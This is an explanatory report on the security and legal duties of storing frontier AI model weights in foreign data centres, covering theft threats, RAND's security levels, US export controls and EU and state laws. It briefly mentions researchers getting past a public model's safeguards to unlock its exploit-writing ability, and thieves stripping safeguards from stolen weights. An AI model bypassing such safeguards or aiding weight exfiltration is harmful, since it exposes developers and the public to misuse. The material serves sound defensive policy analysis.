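# Security obligations for hosting frontier model weights on foreign cloud infrastructure

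## Where model weights are stored and who can reach them

A handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Some of these companies run their models, or plan to, in data centres outside their home country, which requires placing a copy of the model's weights there. The weights are the trained numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run it without its developer. Governments and developers have responded with a patchwork of duties, which come mostly from export controls and security laws, developers' published safety commitments, and contracts with foreign companies and governments.

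How well these obligations can protect model weights depends on physical facts about the machines, above all who can access them and when the weights on them are unencrypted.

### What a copy is, and why it goes abroad

A language model produces text by turning the words so far into a list of numbers, then multiplying that list by a long series of tables of weights to arrive at a likely next word. During training, the developer adjusts the billions of weights in those tables. Afterwards, the weights stay fixed and are stored as a set of files.

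*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), put the size of frontier models' weight files in the terabytes. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Those prices are old, but the gap between them explains the appeal of theft, since a thief pays to run the model but not to train it. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), adds that the thief can run or retrain the model at once, without further research.

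All of this concerns closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights. Users type into a website or connect their own software to an online interface, and machines under the developer's control run the model. However, the speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops and expected developers to move them back into data centres.

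A developer can serve users abroad without sending the weights there. For example, a machine in Virginia can answer a question typed in Frankfurt. But a chip can only run a model whose weights are in its own memory or spread across the memory of neighbouring chips, so a developer that wants to use spare chips and electricity in Abu Dhabi has to send the weights there. Hosting the weights in the users' country also shortens network delays and lets the developer serve customers who must keep their data in that country.

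Host governments can have their own reasons to want the weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on export controls and national AI capability, distinguishes depending on a service run by a foreign operator from possessing a model that can run under national control. A state that worries about a foreign operator switching off the service will want its own copy of the model, though the article adds that possession alone is not an adequate fallback.

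Companies can still copy a model whose weights are stored domestically. Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story from autumn 2026, that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, training their own systems on the outputs of leading Western models. This practice, called distillation, requires only the model's outputs, so it works equally well when the model is hosted in the United States. However, it produces an imitation, and the developer can monitor for it and close the accounts involved. Storing the weights abroad exposes the original model to people with physical access to the servers and to a government that can give those people orders.

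### Why nobody can call a stolen copy back

A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. Even if it does, it cannot confirm that the thief has deleted every copy. It also cannot apply the controls it uses when running the model to a stolen copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary with the weights could remove the safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale.

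Legal takedown requests can sometimes limit the spread of model weights. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observes that large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, and it treats size and use as important to whether such requests can work. They would help against a start-up renting servers, but not against an intelligence service that has its own.

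RAND counts one known case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, Meta's in 2023, and arguably a second, Mistral's in 2024. Both leaks began with a copy the developer had given out. Meta had shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Theft by an intruder is harder to document. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented instance as of December 2025, and Alper wrote months later that only a few cases were known. Both statements are weak evidence that theft is rare, since a careful thief would leave no public record.

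### Who stands around the machine

The host is the company that owns or runs the data centre, though several companies often share that role. The developer owns the weights. Another company may own the chips and decide who repairs them and where they go when the lease ends. The building's owner controls the doors, the guards and the power. A cloud operator runs the software that starts the machines and assigns their storage, so it usually has more technical access than anyone except the developer. The host government can have authority over everyone who works at the site even if it owns nothing there. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists the Emirati company G42 as the likely owner of the chips at Stargate UAE, a site under construction in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI as the user.

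Most setups for hosting model weights abroad resemble one of four arrangements, which differ in who holds the keys needed to decrypt the weights and who has physical access to the hardware.

| Arrangement | Who holds the keys | Who has physical access |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own site abroad | The developer | The developer's staff, plus local guards and repair crews |
| US cloud company's foreign region | The developer, the cloud company or both, usually through a key service that the cloud company runs | The cloud company's staff, many of them local hires |
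| Locally owned site run by US firms | The US operator or the developer | The local owner's staff as well as the operator's |
| Weights handed to a foreign partner | The partner | The partner |

Real deals often mix these arrangements, and a contract can change any single cell in the table, but the developer's control generally weakens from the first row to the last. In the first arrangement, the developer can dismiss a careless technician. In the second, it can complain to a company that answers to the same home government. In the third, the staff who control physical access work for an employer which that government cannot easily reach, although the keys remain in US hands. In the fourth, which RAND calls on-premises deployment, a separate organisation runs the model, and the developer can rely only on what that partner has promised.

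### Encrypted on the disk, readable in the chip

Holding the encryption keys provides only limited protection. Encryption is routinely used to protect weights in storage, so that a stolen disk is useless without the key, and in transit, so that someone tapping a cable cannot read them. RAND expects even a modestly secured developer to keep its keys in a dedicated management system and never to send weights over an unencrypted channel.

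Weights are hardest to protect while they are in use. To load a model, a server fetches the encrypted file and either obtains the key or has a key service unlock the file. It then places the decrypted weights in the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the model's calculations. The weights stay there for as long as the machine serves users, which can be weeks.

The chip needs the true weights to run the model, because each layer computes something like *y = Wx*, where *x* is the incoming list of numbers and *W* is the table of weights. Suppose a cipher turns the weight 3 into 8,214. Doubling the weight should give 6, but doubling the encrypted number gives 16,428, which decrypts to something unrelated. Some ciphers do allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but they are far too slow for a frontier model.

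A developer can hold every encryption key and still have readable weights in a building it does not control. For this reason, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for the most demanding sites, calls for tamper protection around accelerator memory. Confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory while the machine processes it, reduces this risk, but its commercial makers do not claim that it withstands physical attack.

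### Five ways to lose the weights

RAND lists 38 methods an attacker might use to steal weights. For a foreign site, these amount to five threats that require different defences.

The most familiar threat is remote intrusion, in which the attacker gets in through a software flaw or a stolen password without visiting the country. Every new site adds administrator accounts and suppliers, and a weak point can be far from the data centre. RAND cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

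The size of the weights helps protect them against intruders of this kind. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of data or pass them on in conversation, and that moving them covertly is difficult. Sending one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes a little over two hours, which gives a competent security team a chance of noticing.

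Host staff could carry model weights out of a data center, because a drive that holds a terabyte fits in a pocket. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about many things, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Outsiders can also gain inside access by bribing or blackmailing an employee, or by getting an accomplice hired. Developers and their critics disagree about whether a host's employees count as insiders under the developers' safety commitments.

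RAND's list includes armed break-in and military takeover, though both may sound unlikely at a commercial data centre. What raiders obtain depends on whether the machines are running. Accelerator memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so switched-off servers yield little beyond encrypted disks, provided the keys were stored somewhere safer. Raiders can obtain much more if they keep the machines running with help from people who know the systems.

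Compelled access gives a government the data without a break-in. It orders the host to hand over data or admit an official, and the host complies under the law of the country where it operates. RAND mostly analysed secret theft by foreign states, and it warned that organisations based in countries whose intelligence services operate domestically will find protection significantly harder than its analysis implies. A US developer that keeps a copy of its weights in such a country has the same problem with that copy, whatever its security at home.

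The last threat is onward transfer, in which someone with lawful access passes the weights to a third party, perhaps in another country. The Meta and Mistral leaks happened this way. The risk is greatest in the fourth arrangement, where the partner already holds a readable copy and needs no technical skill to send it on.

### RAND's five security levels

Since 2024, most security people have used RAND's scale to say how much protection is enough. The scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a system should withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the attacker definitions with their full figures.

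| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources and real access |
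| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources behind them |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades |

RAND says that a system at security levels SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, or most of them, but for SL5 it says only that one could plausibly claim this. RAND recommends a list of measures for each level, and each list includes the measures for all lower levels. Measures against insiders first appear at SL3, so a site at SL2 may have locked doors and good passwords but little protection against its own technicians.

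RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The levels are best read as a summary of informed opinion, and RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

RAND's security levels rank attackers by people, time and money, so they don't adequately capture the threat from a foreign host government, which may need little of any of these if it has a court order. RAND also wrote its measures for AI developers to carry out themselves, so applying a level to a site that someone else owns extends the scale beyond its original purpose. A developer that meets SL3 at home does not automatically meet it in a rented data center abroad.

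The scale has changed little since 2024, and its use has spread. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues relabelled the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and added a parallel set for research know-how, keeping the same five attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to adopt measures drawn from RAND's report if its models prove proficient at certain dangerous tasks. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, held a workshop on data-centre security in July at which a RAND speaker was scheduled to present an "SL3 Standard". NIST has also issued a draft analysis of threats and security gaps at AI data centres, according to the law-firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). IAPS had complained that no standard specific to such sites existed, and argued that one would let governments write security into their export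 requirements, but the workshop and draft do not yet provide one.

Opinion has changed most on SL5, which RAND called "currently not possible" in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues, writing for a task force of AI companies, security specialists and data-centre firms, now want developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Their design cuts the protected network off from all outside networks and keeps each enclave that holds weights inside a single building. It suits training and internal work, but a site that serves the public over the internet could not follow it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes further, arguing that developers could already use proven technology to build SL5 sites for running models. These sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and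 pilot projects. An ordinary commercial region abroad does not fit any of these uses, so whatever a developer rents there is unlikely to meet SL5.

### One site and ten

A developer that serves users worldwide from foreign infrastructure will store its weights at several sites. Suppose, for illustration, that it uses ten sites, each with an independent 2% chance per year of having the weights stolen. The chance that all ten avoid theft for a year is 0.98^10, or about 82%. That leaves about an 18% chance of at least one theft, which would expose the whole model because each site holds a complete copy. Over five years at the same rate, the chance of at least one theft is about 64%.

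The 2% figure is invented, and nobody outside the companies could supply a better one. Alper reported that US congressman Ro Khanna sent letters dated 30 September 2026 to five of the companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asking for data on every known attempt to reach their weights.

The assumption that the sites fail independently is also doubtful, because all ten may run the same software under the same cloud operator. RAND describes how well-funded attackers look for flaws in widely used programs and then exploit them against many targets, since reusing a flaw takes almost no extra resources. If every flaw exposed either all ten sites or none, the yearly chance of losing the weights would fall back to 2%. If no two sites ever failed in the same year, it would be 20%, the upper limit. But if the sites share flaws, the 2% figure may itself be too low, because an attacker will spend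 far more to find a flaw that exposes ten sites than one that exposes a single site.

An attacker who needs only one copy will also look for the site with the weakest security or the most compliant host, and strong security at the other nine will not stop them. RAND says of stray copies in general that a less secure one lets an attacker steal the weights, however good the rest of the developer's security is.

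## Export controls on sending weights abroad

As of December 2026, no US rule imposes a general licence requirement on model weights, so a US developer can send the weights of a closed-weight model to a data centre in most countries without an export licence. The developer may still need a licence because of the country, the recipient or the intended use, or because the Commerce Department has demanded one in writing, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

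Until November 2026, the regulations contained a general control on weights. Commerce never enforced it, but it is the most detailed US design for such a control so far, and a future rule would probably borrow from it.

### The design of the 2025 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs most US export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in 2025. Much of the framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, concerned chips. For weights, it added entry 4E091 to BIS's list of controlled items and required a licence to export, reexport or transfer anything in that entry, whatever the destination.

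BIS justified the worldwide requirement on the grounds that a stolen copy is hard to contain. It also accepted that US developers may need to store models abroad, so it wrote exceptions into the rule.

The entry covered closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The total included fine-tuning but not data collection or preparation. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 20,000 chips would take a little under five months to reach the threshold. BIS chose computation as a stand-in for capability because the two tend to rise together, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

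The threshold could also rise as better models were published. BIS exempted published weights, and a closed-weight model needed a licence only if its training took at least 10^26 operations and at least as many as a developer would need to match the best published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download.

By now, this exemption might have removed many older US models from the control. In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. By July 2026, according to an article in The National Law Review, US government evaluators had judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, comparable overall to a US model released about six months earlier. Someone would still have had to estimate *N* before applying BIS's formula.

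The control also did not cover models built on published weights if the developer's own training added no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of *N*, whichever was higher.

BIS also claimed authority over weights trained outside the United States. It treated a foreign data centre as a plant and the weights as its product. If the plant's major components included advanced chips under US export control, BIS counted the weights as subject to US law wherever they were sent. A Brazilian company that trained a model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in São Paulo would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a customer in Chile.

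BIS presumed that it would approve applications to send weights to 18 listed foreign partners, including Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. For all other destinations it applied a presumption of denial, which the applicant had to overcome. One passage of BIS's explanation describes a presumption of denial for every application, but the more detailed passage limits it to unlisted destinations.

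Many transfers would not have required a licence application. A licence exception let companies based in the United States or a listed country, with no ultimate parent based elsewhere, receive weights almost anywhere. It did not cover transfers to Macau or to countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China. The exception therefore depended mainly on who received the weights. A US developer could have sent them to its own subsidiary in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but would have needed one to send them to the Emirati company G42, and BIS would have presumptively denied the application.

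BIS was less explicit about the common case where a developer keeps ownership of the weights and the host's staff run the machines. For this exception, it defined the ultimate consignee as the owner of the item. That suggests a host did not become the ultimate consignee merely by owning the building, though its status would have been less clear if its staff could read the weights.

### Who had to secure the building

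The exception for weights came with three conditions:

- The company obtaining the weights, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in the United States or a listed country.
- The company obtaining them was located outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries.
- The weights would go into a facility that complied with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of BIS's security guidelines for approved data centres, which are in supplement no. 10 to part 748 of its regulations.

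The facility did not need BIS's approval as long as it complied with those paragraphs. BIS introduced the storage conditions as a safeguard where the risk of diversion was heightened, but the exception's wording applied them in every country, so a US developer's site in Frankfurt would also have had to comply.

Exporters and reexporters could use the exception only if they ensured that the end user had put the security measures in place. This requirement was demanding for a developer renting space in someone else's building, since the host would carry out many of the measures.

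Chip exporters had to obtain a signed certification from the buyer and, for large orders, file it with BIS. The exception required no such certification for weights, so the developer had to get the facts right and had no standard form to show that it had tried.

BIS's separate approval scheme for data centres that import chips accounted for sites shared by several companies. The chip owner had to name the other parties, and BIS could demand written assurances from them. If a different company operated the chips, both the owner and the operator needed approval. None of these requirements applied to a developer that used the exception for weights at a site outside the scheme.

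### How the rule ended

Most of the compliance duties were to begin on 15 May 2025, and the three storage paragraphs on 15 January 2026. On 13 May 2025, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it (WilmerHale, *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused*, 2025). The storage conditions were therefore never tested in practice.

Commerce's press release did not amend the regulation, so entry 4E091 and the provision on foreign-trained weights stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule. The National Law Review reports that the office concluded in May 2026 that it was, and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. For eighteen months,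 a developer that sent covered weights abroad without a licence or an exception could cite the press release in its defence, but was still breaching the regulation as written.

Commerce finally removed the control in an interim final rule about chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) gives the Federal Register citation. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the interim rule removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including entry 4E091, but keeps a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over foreign-made advanced chips. Neither controls weights. The provision on foreign-trained weights applied only to items in 4E091, so it no longer covers anything.

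The legal status of transfers made before November 2026 is less certain. Repealing a rule does not ordinarily excuse earlier breaches of it, and BIS has shown some willingness to revisit past conduct. *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, also in The National Law Review, interprets the November rule to mean that certain rentals of computing power to Chinese companies have been violations since 2023. Still, BIS had publicly promised not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, and it would struggle to defend penalizing a developer that had relied on that promise.

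### What a developer has to check now

With 4E091 gone, a developer should first check whether any other entry on the control list fits its weights. If none does, the weights most naturally fall into EAR99, the category for items that US export law covers but the list does not name. EAR99 items can go to most places without a licence, but they need one for embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, for recipients on government blacklists, and for certain uses, including weapons of mass destruction and some foreign military intelligence. Several of these restrictions depend partly on what the developer knows about the host and its customers.

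The table compares the position under the 2025 rule with the current position for a closed-weight model above the old threshold. It applies where Commerce has sent no letter and neither the recipient nor the use triggers another restriction.

| Transfer | 2025 rule as written | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To a US developer's own subsidiary in Germany or the UAE | No licence if the facility met the storage conditions | No licence |
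| To a company based in the UAE | Licence, with a presumption of denial | No licence |
| To a company based in China | Licence, with a presumption of denial | No licence, though the other restrictions are more likely to apply |
| Access for a foreign user through an online interface | No new restriction | No general requirement |

The November rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports the shipments. The weights that will run on those chips can be sent there without a licence, although they are far easier to divert than the chips.

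A host's other customers can also create licensing problems for a developer. The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides companies based in China, or in another embargoed country, with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit also covers access through an intermediary, and that it can apply to chips already installed if their use changes. A host that takes on a large Chinese customer may therefore need a licence for machines that a US developer had planned to share. If the developer serves Chinese companies from a foreign site, that traffic may also count towards the limit.

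The Commerce Department has occasionally restricted weights through the conditions it sets on chip exports. In January 2026 it agreed to consider exports of Nvidia's H200-class chips to China case by case, subject to nine certifications. According to the National Law Review, these include a commitment by cloud companies not to transfer model weights trained on the chips. A developer that rents such chips should ask its supplier what commitments it has made.

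### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed one to Anthropic covering its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5, the more powerful model, went only to selected organisations. Fable 5 was a version for the public with added safeguards. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an article on Mondaq, says the letter followed a US company's warning that researchers had found a way past those safeguards, which would let users access the model's full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

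Commerce required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models, and for access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, had exempted permanent employees of US and allied companies. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

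Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind most of these controls. That section lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, allows BIS to require a licence for any item under its authority when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

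Mayer Brown's Mondaq article accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person in every country on those grounds. Commerce could answer with the argument BIS made in 2025, that a stolen copy can be sent anywhere instantly, so a risk in one country is a risk everywhere. That argument works well for the weights themselves but is much weaker for ordinary users, who have no copy to pass on.

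The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to HSF Kramer, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. In July, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved US institutions. Anthropic had limited access to it before the first letter arrived, so that restriction alone does not show that an export control was still in force.

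One customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued to have the directive cancelled, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. The case, *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225, was pending in early July 2026. By then Commerce had withdrawn the controls, so the government could argue that the case is moot. Legion could reply that Commerce remains free to send another letter.

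Commerce published neither letter, so a host or customer cannot look up whether a developer is subject to one. Moving weights between two hosts in the UAE would count as an in-country transfer, which would require a licence under a letter with the June wording. A developer with copies abroad needs to be able to stop transfers of them, possibly within hours.

### Whether access to a model is an export

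Sending a file of weights to Abu Dhabi puts a controllable item in another country, while answering a question from Abu Dhabi on a machine in Virginia sends only the answer abroad. The June letter treated both as exports, but the difference matters when choosing where to host, because a developer can often answer foreign users' questions remotely instead of sending the weights abroad.

Mayer Brown's Mondaq article cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies rely on these opinions, which are still on BIS's website. The Diffusion Rule was consistent with them because it placed no new limits on access through online interfaces. BIS presented such access as a way for people abroad to benefit from models whose weights remained controlled.

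Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. An unpassed bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, since legislators sometimes write one only to clarify the law. However, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS itself had advocated for the bill. That makes it harder for the agency to claim that it already had this authority.

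The case for treating access as an export rests mainly on what the models can do. A foreign intelligence service that wants to break into a power company may not care whether it holds the weights, as long as the model will find the flaw and write the attack. There is also a textual argument, because the statute defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and a model's answer could contain such information. But that argument would justify controls on particular answers far more easily than a ban on every foreign user, most of whom ask for nothing sensitive. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce never identified which controlled items the models were supposedly necessary for.

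Under existing law, the case against seems stronger. Commerce may still get much of what it wants by attaching duties to things plainly under its authority. The November rule does this with chips by treating a change to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer of the hardware, so BIS does not have to call each hour of rented computing an export. WilmerHale doubts that the statute supports every part of the rule, but the hardware at least gives BIS something physical to regulate.

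BIS could try the same approach with weights. Because a copy in a foreign data centre is an item abroad, BIS could write a rule that treats using it to serve a forbidden class of customer as an in-country transfer. BIS would find that argument harder to make about a copy in the United States. Hosting abroad therefore exposes a developer to more legal and security risk, even while no general control on weights is in force.

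### Encrypted copies

One provision takes some foreign copies outside the licensing system altogether. Under 15 CFR 734.18(a)(5), sending or storing technology or software abroad is not an export if four conditions hold:

- The material is unclassified.
- It stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and nobody gives a third party the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140, with key management that follows NIST's guidance, or is at least as effective.
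- Nobody intentionally stores it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo.

A developer might encrypt its weights in Virginia, keep the keys there and store the encrypted file in Frankfurt as a backup. If the encryption is good enough, this is not an export, so the developer would not have needed a licence under the Diffusion Rule. It probably would not need one under a letter like Anthropic's either, since that letter required licences for exports, reexports and transfers.

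The developer is most likely to lose the protection of the provision through the way it manages the keys. If the cloud company that stores the backup also runs the key service and can unlock the file, the developer has arguably given a third party the means of decryption. The developer can avoid this problem by keeping the keys on equipment that only it controls.

To serve customers from Frankfurt, the developer must release a decryption key to a machine in Germany, because the chips there need readable weights. Under 15 CFR 734.19, sending a key can require the same authorisation as sending the technology if the sender knows that the key will lead to an unauthorised release. Encrypting the weights in transit does not help much when the developer plans to decrypt them on arrival. If a licence requirement applies to the weights, the developer should assume that it applies to live use abroad.

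A developer using confidential computing could counter that it is both sender and recipient, and that no third party can decrypt anything, if only its own software, inside a protected chip, ever receives the key. The regulation partly supports this reading because it requires encryption only up to the recipient's own in-country security boundary. But that boundary would be a chip in a building that the host controls, where physical attack remains possible. A developer under a licence requirement would be wise to get BIS's written opinion before relying on this reading.

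## Security laws that apply wherever the weights are

Export controls apply when weights cross a border or change hands. Security laws in the European Union and three US states apply to the company that developed the model, and they still apply after the weights arrive. A developer that needs no export licence to send a model to Abu Dhabi may still have duties under EU, California and New York law for the copy it keeps in Abu Dhabi.

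These duties vary widely in strength. Under a duty to describe, the developer has to publish how it deals with a risk, such as a host's technician copying the weights, even if it does very little about it. Under a duty to comply, it has to do what it published. Under a duty to achieve, it has to protect the weights to a standard set by someone else, and keeping its own promises is no defence. California, New York and Illinois impose the first two duties. Only the EU imposes the third, and its law describes the required level of protection only as "adequate".

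### "Adequate" protection in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its security duty on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models offered in Europe. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, notes that the European Commission can also designate smaller models. A provider that places its model on the EU market owes the duty even if its offices and machines are elsewhere.

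Article 55(1)(d), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires the provider to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model". The second phrase covers the machines the model runs on, whoever owns them, so a developer that rents servers abroad still has this duty.

The European Commission's *Recital 115*, one of the Act's introductory notes, is a little less strict. It calls for protection of the model and its physical infrastructure, "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle". Physical protection is plainly appropriate for a rented data centre holding readable weights, and a recital only helps to interpret an article, so "if appropriate" gives a developer weak grounds for leaving the building's security to its host.

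The security duty in Article 55 also seems to cover a copy that serves only customers in the Gulf, though this case is harder. The article mainly addresses risks "at Union level", and the developer could argue that no European uses that copy. However, anyone who steals it has the same model that the developer sells in Europe, and can use it against Europeans. If the duty covered only the copies that serve Europe, a thief could take the model from a poorly secured site in Abu Dhabi, however well the developer protected it in Frankfurt.

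### The Code's attackers and measures

Article 55 does not define "adequate", but it lets providers rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance. The Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that its protection is adequate. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Code's security measures are meant to prevent unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft.

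Each signatory first writes a security goal naming the attackers its measures should stop. The goal must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects, given what its models can do now and are likely to be able to do soon. The compulsory part resembles RAND's SL3, the level for cybercrime syndicates and insiders.

The compulsory part does not cover state attackers, so a signatory has to plan for them only if it expects them to attack. This is a serious gap for foreign hosting, where the host's government may be the most capable attacker. Still, a developer that stores weights with a company that must obey its government's orders would struggle to explain why it did not expect that government to target them.

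The Code then lists measures for meeting the goal. Several of them bear directly on a host:

- The developer keeps a secure register of every device and location that stores weights.
- It encrypts weights in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only into temporary memory for legitimate use.
- It uses confidential computing where appropriate.
- It limits physical access to data centres to people who need it, and has the sites inspected for unauthorised people and devices.
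- It runs background checks on employees and contractors who could plausibly get access to the weights.
- It has outside specialists review and attack its defences.

A signatory to the Code may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For example, a developer whose landlord refuses inspections might install tamper-detecting server cages and post its own guards. Signatories may also phase the measures in as their models become more capable. But they can't drop the objective of keeping unauthorised people away from the machines, even if someone else owns the building.

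The commitment exempts models less capable than one anyone can download, much as BIS's 2025 rule does. For other models, it lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, even if the developer launches a commercial service before then.

The Commission gained the power to enforce Article 55 in August 2026. It can demand a provider's security documents and ask for further information, so a developer should be ready to say where its copies of the weights are, who can access them and why it considers their protection adequate.

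### The same sentence in three states

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, imposes a security duty on large frontier developers. These are companies that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, they must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, a document on how the company manages catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. One of them is how it protects "unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by people inside the company or outside it.

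New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same words about weights. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, so a regulator has more reason to object to a vague description. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's looser wording, and its framework requirement begins in 2028.

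According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, the three laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" there. Since the law covers the model as a whole, a copy in Abu Dhabi appears to fall under it as long as New Yorkers can use the same model, even if a copy elsewhere serves them.

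None of the three laws sets a level of security. The sentence about weights does not specify an attacker to defend against, an encryption standard or who may enter a server room. Frameworks must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so if NIST produces one for AI data centres, developers will have to explain what they do with it, but they will not have to adopt it. CSIS found that nearly all the frameworks it compared require security measures. These laws do so only indirectly, because the developer chooses its own measures and then has to keep to them.

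Suppose one developer promises in its framework to "restrict access to authorised personnel", while another promises that no host employee will ever enter its server room unaccompanied. A host technician with a valid badge then enters each company's server room alone. The second developer has broken its framework and the first probably hasn't, although the second may well be the safer company. New York's attorney general can seek a penalty when a developer fails to comply with its own framework, so a cautious lawyer will advise against specific promises.

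A developer can also change its framework, and in all three states it has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it. It could drop a rule that a new foreign host cannot meet, and the public might not find out for up to a month. It may also redact published documents to protect its cybersecurity, as long as it describes in general terms what it removed and keeps the full text for five years. Some redaction is necessary because security details would help attackers, but outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a framework covers hosts at all.

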